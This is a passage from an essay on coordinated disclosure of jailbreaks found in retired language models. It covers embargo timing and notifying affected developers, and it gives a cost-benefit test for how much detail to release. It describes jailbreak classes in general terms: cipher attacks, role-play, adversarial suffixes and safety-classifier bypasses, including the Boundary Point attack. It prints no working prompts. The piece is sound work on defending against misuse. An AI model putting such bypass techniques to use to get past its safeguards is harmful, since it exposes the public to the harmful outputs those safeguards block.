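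The CVE Program's rules treat a flaw in shared code as one flaw with one identifier, even if some of the affected products are out of support. Under a similar rule for jailbreaks, nobody could describe a jailbreak as affecting only a retired model if it also worked on the successor. The rule is harder to apply to models because no one can point to the part of a model that makes a persuasion technique work, whereas an engineer can check whether two programs contain the same code. A finder has to infer a shared weakness from tests, which may miss it.

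Jailbreaks also lack a shared public catalogue like the CVE list. Under the CVE program's rules, organisations cannot refuse a flaw an identifier merely because it involves AI, and there is a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services. But under the same rules, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability. A safety classifier arguably fits that description, so many jailbreaks would probably not qualify. Without identifiers, the public has a harder time telling whether a jailbreak of a new model was already reported in an older one.

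### Why a class of jailbreak is harder to patch

Blocking one jailbreak usually leaves some variants working. Fixing the whole class is in some ways like fixing the master-key locks, because the weakness comes from a useful feature. A model that could not follow a fictional setting or decode unusual text would be safer but less useful. Unlike a locksmith, the developer can install even a partial fix everywhere at once.

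The Zero Day Initiative has separate deadlines for faulty patches, and these may suit jailbreaks better than its usual 120 days. The vendor gets 30 days if a critical flaw is under attack or soon will be, 60 if the flaw is serious but the first patch gives some protection, and 90 otherwise. A jailbreak that works again in a slightly different form after a fix is a similar problem. The developer already understands the technique, so it should need less time than it did for the first report.

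When a jailbreak affects several companies, CERT/CC's guidance gives reasons for both a longer and a shorter embargo. It allows more time for fixes that require fundamental changes, which might include retraining a model. But it recommends considering a shorter embargo when many vendors are involved, because each additional vendor makes a leak more likely. It also suggests using an independent coordinator to notify the vendors, which would help a researcher who doesn't know whom to contact at five AI companies.

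Another difference is that protecting software may require millions of users and administrators to install a patch or disconnect a device, and a vendor can't tell them all in confidence. A few developers control the leading hosted models, and a finder can tell them privately, so public details help less in defending these models than in defending software. They help more when the affected companies are numerous or unknown, for instance when many small firms have built products on the same open-weight model. CERT/CC favours earlier publication in such cases, partly because it helps to identify the companies that need a fix.

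Finders may still feel that their decision matters little because someone else will soon publish the jailbreak. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what they would want the whole field to do. If everyone who had a retired model's jailbreak that still worked on other models published the working prompt on the day the old model was withdrawn, developers would face a batch of ready-made attacks on their current models with every retirement.

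## Deciding what to release, to whom and when

A finder doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Different levels of detail can go to different people on different dates, and the levels that inform the public most are often those that help attackers least. The decision has five steps:

1. Work out what level of detail each purpose needs, and choose the lowest level that serves it.
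2. Notify every developer with a live model on which the jailbreak works.
3. Set a date on which the embargo ends.
4. On that date, publish the record of the jailbreak: that it existed, which models it affected and when, and how severe it was (levels 1 to 3). Add the class of technique (level 4) unless that would point attackers to a model they can still use.
5. Add further detail only if its benefit exceeds the harm it is likely to do, using the test below.

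The record comes first because nobody can undo a release. For this reason, Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure decision for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark as irreversible. A finder who publishes too little can still add more later.

### Matching the detail to the purpose

| Purpose | Who needs the details | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a live model | Its developer | The mechanism and working prompts, in private |
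| Warning customers | Companies that build on the model | Affected versions, dates and severity |
| Checking the finding | One or two independent experts | Prompts and answers, under controlled access |
| Improving other defences | Other developers and researchers | The class of technique, sometimes the mechanism |
| Getting credit | A trusted record-keeper | A dated copy of the finding |

Only some of these purposes require publication. Researchers often want credit, for example, but Maple and colleagues point out that timestamped submissions can preserve it without giving attackers anything to use.

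Controlled access can also replace publication when the purpose is to let others check the result. MLCommons reserves its prompts, the models' answers and the human ratings for authorised auditors and researchers. But the only review of the attacks it has mentioned so far was by one of its own member organisations, so sceptics still have to trust an insider. A finder with a single jailbreak can easily avoid this problem by choosing a reviewer with no ties to the finder or the developer.

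The finder should apply the same limits to software as to text. *ADVERSA* withholds its attack prompts but releases a 70-billion-parameter model trained to write such prompts. Anyone with enough computing power can use it to generate new ones, so withholding the originals protects less than it seems to. A tool that writes working prompts belongs at level 6 with the prompts.

### Notifying every affected developer

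Disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". The same is true of any jailbreak that transfers between models, universal or not. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that researchers sometimes tell only one developer about a flaw that affects many. That mistake is especially easy to make with a retired model, because its developer is the obvious company to contact. If Alder, the invented model from earlier, has been retired but the jailbreak works on Birch, Birch's developer needs the report most.

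Longpre and Appel propose a standard form for flaw reports. It includes the system, the dates, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, it also includes how often the bad answers appear. The finder should start the report with a list of live models on which the jailbreak works, or a busy developer may close the report as a problem with an old product.

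Some developers are hard to reach. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, describes reporting one technique to three companies:

- **Anthropic.** Rivasseau emailed its user safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but got no meaningful feedback and found no other channel for jailbreaks. He then wrote to individual researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. One answered and promised to pass the report on.
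- **OpenAI.** He used its content reporting form on 20 May. The company replied within days and sent the findings to the responsible teams.
- **Google.** He reported the technique twice through Gemini's own reporting tool and received no reply.

The jailbreak technique Rivasseau tested worked best on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had already marked for deprecation. It also produced a minimal result on Sonnet 4.5 and a full jailbreak of Google's Gemini 3, so publishing all the details when Sonnet 4 was retired would have exposed Gemini 3 to attack.

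A jailbreak may still work after the developer marks it as resolved. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher reported two jailbreaks of Claude, and Anthropic marked both as resolved. He says he later retried one, found that the same prompts still worked, and got no answer to his emails. This is one man's claim, retold by a news site. But retesting takes little time, and a finder should do it before describing any jailbreak as fixed.

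When a developer doesn't respond, the finder should try another contact, keep a dated list of the attempts, and then ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. A silent developer has probably not blocked the technique, so a working prompt would be at its most dangerous. Silence is therefore a weaker reason to publish everything about a jailbreak than it is in software security, where researchers often cite it. Publishing the dates of the unanswered reports is a safer way to apply pressure.

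### Setting the end date

Software vendors typically get 30 to 120 days' notice before a flaw is disclosed. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) allowed a similar period before publishing *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which describes an automated attack on safety classifiers. They gave the two companies they had tested at least six weeks' notice, during which both reproduced the attack with the researchers' help and began work on defences.

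Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which would suggest much longer embargoes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Either way, an embargo only has to last long enough for the developer to block the known technique, because waiting until the underlying weakness was gone might take forever.

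For a jailbreak that works on a live model, a 45-day embargo is a reasonable starting point, with one 45-day extension if the developer explains how it is using the time. If the jailbreak fails on every live model the finder tried, two weeks should be enough for the developer to check whether any private customers still use the retired model. If several companies are affected, they should all get the same publication date, because the first publication ends the embargo for everyone.

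The embargo period should start when the finder sends the report. An embargo that starts or ends with a model's retirement depends on a date that the developer can move.

### Publishing the record

The record should state the exact version of the retired model, the dates of the report and any reply, the severity and who rated it, the live models that the finder tested, and the number of attempts and successes. MLCommons requires results on sensitive harms for a named model to include a margin of error. Its own benchmark could not meet that requirement, partly because the automated judge made too many mistakes and partly because each category of harm had only 24 test requests. MLCommons therefore withheld named models' results for individual categories. A finder with only three screenshots should be at least as careful about claiming that a named model is unsafe.

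A live model that is still vulnerable when the embargo ends is a harder case. Attackers who read that a role-play technique works on Birch learn which model to target and what to try. But if the record doesn't name Birch, its customers can't protect themselves, and its developer escapes criticism for not acting. The best compromise is usually to name the model and leave out the class of technique. The finder can add the class once the developer has blocked most versions of the technique.

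### The test for further detail

The finder should release a further level of detail only if:

*B* > *t* × (1 − *k*) × *h*

Here *B* is the added public benefit of releasing that level, *t* is the chance that the technique works on a live model, *k* is the chance that likely attackers already have it, and *h* is the expected loss if they use it. Multiplying by (1 − *k*) removes the harm that would happen without the release. *B* and *h* can be in any units, as long as they are the same.

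The finder has to run the test separately for each level. If readers could rebuild the prompt from the explanation, the values on the right-hand side are nearly the same for both levels.

**The benefit (*B*)** should include only what this level of disclosure adds. If the public can already judge the developer from the record, and an independent expert has confirmed the finding in private, publishing the prompt may add very little.

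Retests on current models give a starting value for **the chance that the jailbreak works (*t*)**. The finder should then raise *t* to allow for adapted versions, untested models and future models, because the details will stay public. For example, Rivasseau's technique produced only gibberish on GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, which could not follow the cipher, but it worked on some of their more capable successors. A finder who had tested it only on the older models would have put *t* close to zero.

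**The chance that attackers already have it (*k*).** Searching forums and published papers helps the finder estimate *k*, but the value depends on which attackers the finder has in mind. A group with its own jailbreaking tutors may know a technique that a lone amateur doesn't. The finder should use the value for the least informed group that could do serious harm with the technique.

**The expected loss (*h*)** is an average over all possible outcomes, so rare disasters can dominate it. For example, if there is a 1% chance of losing 10,000 units and otherwise no loss, the expected loss is 100 units, but someone who pictured a typical misuse would estimate zero. MLCommons avoids this error by judging its materials on their worst realistic harm. For each category, it considers how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is, and whether the content has any lawful purpose. It also considers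 how sophisticated the likely attackers are and whether they mainly lack information or materials. If they mainly lack information, publication removes their main obstacle.

### Three invented cases

In all three cases, Alder has been retired and the finder is deciding whether to publish a working prompt. The finder estimates the added benefit at 5 units. All the numbers are invented.

The first jailbreak is an adversarial suffix. It has failed hundreds of times on every live model the finder tried, and close copies have circulated on forums for a year. The second is a role-play technique that few people know, and it works on an older model that is still for sale. The third gets past the classifier that blocked weapons requests on Alder, and the developer now uses the same classifier on Alder 2.

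| | Suffix | Role-play | Classifier bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works on a live model (*t*) | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance that attackers have it (*k*) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *t* × (1 − *k*) | 0.002 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Expected loss if they use it (*h*) | 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Expected harm from release | 0.2 | 32 | 45,000 |
| Added benefit (*B*) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Release the prompt? | Yes | No | No |

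Releasing the role-play technique is 160 times as harmful as releasing the suffix, even though both would do the same damage if an attacker used them successfully. The gap is so wide because *t* and *k* tend to shift the harm in the same direction, since developers have often blocked the techniques that attackers already know.

For the classifier bypass, *h* matters far more than the other inputs. Even with the suffix's favourable values for *t* and *k*, the expected harm would be 200 units, more than six times that of the role-play technique. The benefit would have to be 9,000 times larger to justify releasing the prompt. The finder can get most of that benefit by giving the prompt to the developer and to a government institute that tests safeguards.

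The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse the decision.

| Case | Chance that it works (*t*) | Chance that attackers have it (*k*) | Expected loss (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix: withhold if | above 0.5 | no value is enough | above 2,500 |
| Role-play: release if | below about 0.06 | above about 0.88 | below about 16 |
| Classifier bypass: release if | below about 1 in 18,000 | above 0.9999 | below about 11 |

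For the suffix, the finder can ignore *k*, because the expected harm would be only 2 units even if no attacker had ever seen it. The finder should check *h*, which could easily exceed 2,500 for a suffix that had worked on weapons requests.

The role-play decision could change within months. If the older model leaves the market and the technique fails in retests on the others, *t* may fall below 0.06. Somebody else might also post the technique, which would raise *k*. The finder should therefore set a date to run the test again.

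No realistic amount of testing could bring the estimated chance that the classifier bypass works below 1 in 18,000. Even if the developer replaced the classifier, a variant of the bypass might get past the new one. The finder should plan to keep the bypass prompt private indefinitely.

### Which inputs are guesses

Of the four inputs, *t* is the easiest to measure, though the allowance for future models is a guess. A search can show that *k* is high but not that it is low, since attackers don't publish everything they know. Estimates of *B* and *h* are mostly judgement. For most jailbreaks, nobody has the data to tell whether *h* is 100 or 1,000.

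The formula is still useful because many decisions stay the same even when the estimates are far off. Suppose the finder thinks that, for the role-play technique, *t* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 and *k* from 0.1 to 0.6. The expected harm then ranges from 8 to 54 units, and the finder should withhold the prompt throughout that range. For the suffix, suppose *t* could be as high as 0.1 and *k* as low as 0.6. The expected harm rises to 4 units, just under the benefit of 5. A slightly higher *h* would reverse the decision, so the finder should estimate *h* more carefully before publishing.

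A finder who wants to publish will tend to choose values of *k* and *h* that justify it, and a developer will tend to choose values that don't. It helps to have someone with no stake in the result estimate both before seeing the finder's values. If the two sets of estimates lead to different answers, the finder should withhold the detail for now, because a detail withheld by mistake can still be published later.

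### When to wait even if the test allows release

A release that passes the test may still be premature. Suppose the benefit is 5 units, and the finder estimates a 10% chance that release would cause 40 units of harm and a 90% chance of none. The expected harm is 4 units, so publishing now is worth 1 unit on average.

Now suppose that Alder 2 comes out next month and a retest on it will show whether publishing is safe. If the finder waits, they have a 90% chance of publishing safely and gaining 5 units, or 4.5 on average. Even if the delay reduces the benefit by half a unit, waiting yields an average of 4 units, compared with 1 for publishing now.

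Waiting to disclose a retired model's jailbreaks often does little harm, since nobody urgently needs the old prompts. But it is only worthwhile if the finder expects to learn something in the meantime. If no new model or reply is due, further delay only postpones the benefit of disclosure.

### Where others have drawn the line

Neither of the two most detailed examples from 2026 includes working prompts. The MLCommons benchmark publishes an overall grade for each model, and results for each kind of harm and attack averaged across all the models. It withholds the specific attacks, the finished prompts and the code. One reason for withholding them is that developers could train their models on published test prompts, which would raise the models' scores without making them safer in general. That reason doesn't apply to most finders, because someone who reports a single jailbreak wants the developer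 to train against it.

MLCommons gave two categories of harm equal scrutiny but plans to publish different levels of detail about them. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more specific than averages across models. For child sexual exploitation, it plans to publish results for named models in future, because child-safety experts advised that organisations working against such abuse would find them valuable. The decision therefore depended on the benefit to people who could act on the results as well as the severity of the harm.

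Davies and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, had a harder decision. Their attack had worked against the classifiers that guarded two companies' live models from biological misuse, so both *t* and *h* were high. They published the central idea but withheld the attack strings, the code and some of the method. The paper's only full example uses a simple test classifier they set up themselves. A finder can likewise demonstrate a technique on a harmless stand-in.

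They gave three reasons for publishing. No single patch would remove the weakness, so everyone who relies on such classifiers needed to know about it. The central idea was natural enough that sophisticated attackers were probably exploring it already. The work also pointed to a better defence, looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. The second reason is an estimate of *k*, and the paper offers no direct evidence for it. The case for publishing depends more on the other two reasons, and on whether the omissions made the attack hard to rebuild.

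The team tested this by watching experienced engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that it required substantial further research. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* adds that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. These results are much better evidence than an author's opinion that a description is too vague to misuse. Any finder can run a small version of the test by giving the draft to a skilled colleague who has never seen the prompt and who uses AI tools, as an attacker would. If the colleague can rebuild the jailbreak in a day, the draft discloses level 6, even if its author meant to disclose less.

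Needing several weeks of expert work would stop most amateurs, but it might not stop a state or a well-funded criminal group. The omissions gave defenders time, and both companies used it to develop specific countermeasures.

Jailbreakers outside institutions face similar choices. Pliny the Liberator, who had publicly claimed a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, decided in July to withhold a technique and was worried about further bans on models, which was understandable so soon after the suspension of Fable 5. Losing a useful model harms the public, and the formula leaves out this harm unless the finder adds it to *h*. Unlike most of the other harm, it can result from merely announcing that a jailbreak exists. Publishing an independent severity rating with the announcement makes an overreaction less likely.

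### Proposals for a shared reporting system

Finders currently have to arrange most of this themselves. Shayne Longpre, who co-wrote the proposal for a standard report form, said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that flaws tend to get lost in private emails or end up on social media, and that neither ensures a fix. Three proposals would give finders another way to report flaws.

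Longpre and 33 co-authors want developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and to accept reports about safety as well as security. They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every affected party, including companies that host models or build products on them. The center would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time.

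Barton-Cooper and Gleave begin with four changes that developers could make at once:

- limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful outputs, and let finders tell governments and other affected developers;
- publish the criteria for severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm;
- regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with one another.

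The last of these could build on the information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum has already arranged among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the companies use it.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would verify who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak, notify all the affected developers and governments at the same time, and help the finder publish when the embargo ends. Participating developers would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

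FLARE-AI is the only one of the three that is already a working tool. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released it in July 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It is free software that sends a finder's report into CERT/CC's existing process for coordinating disclosure, so it doesn't require a new institution. But it is at an early stage, and developers can ignore the reports it sends.

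That is also the main objection to the other proposals. A coordinator can notify a company but can't make it act. Its strongest tool is probably publicity, since a table showing how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks would embarrass the slow ones without helping attackers. This works only if the coordinator is allowed to publish without the developers' consent, and it would be under pressure not to publish if they funded it.

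A clearinghouse that stored working jailbreaks for every leading model would also be an attractive target for thieves. It could reduce this risk by keeping only the records and passing the prompts straight to the developers, but that would make it harder to grade severity independently.

The UK's cyber and AI security agencies broadly support crowdsourced searches for ways around AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But an open channel would also attract many weak or mistaken reports, and sorting the serious ones from the rest takes expertise that is in short supply, especially in biology.

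Other objections concern the comparison with software. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that people expect AI models to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer may not be a flaw. A valid report usually needs statistical evidence. Outsiders often can't see which version of a model they are using, and once a developer has changed it, nobody else can reproduce the problem. Cattell and colleagues suggest an independent panel to settle disputes between finders and developers.

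If a coordinator receives a report after the model is retired, the finder's logs are its only evidence. Anyone who has an unreported jailbreak of a deprecated model should therefore report it before the retirement date. If they can't, they should save complete records of their tests while the model still runs.

None of these schemes fits open-weight models easily. *Policy Pulse* notes that with capable open-weight models, disclosure also affects fine-tuned versions that nobody controls. No coordinator could notify everyone who runs one.

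### Whether retirement changes anyone's rules

None of the terms or proposals described here lets a finder publish just because a model has been retired. The bounty terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote from Anthropic and OpenAI make no exception for retired models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose allowing publication after a fix or a reasonable period, and Longpre and Appel propose allowing it after a set delay. The state bills that Disclose.io reviewed probably don't give finders a right to publish either, because they regulate developers. Laws elsewhere may differ, and a finder who has signed an NDA should get legal advice before treating a model's retirement as permission to publish.

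A developer could easily add such a rule. It might promise that when it retires a model, it will publish a list of the jailbreaks reported against that model, with their dates and severity, and release finders from any duty to keep those facts secret. Prompts, mechanisms and harmful outputs would stay confidential until they passed a separate test. The developer would have to check which listed jailbreaks still worked on its current models, but it has good reason to do that anyway.
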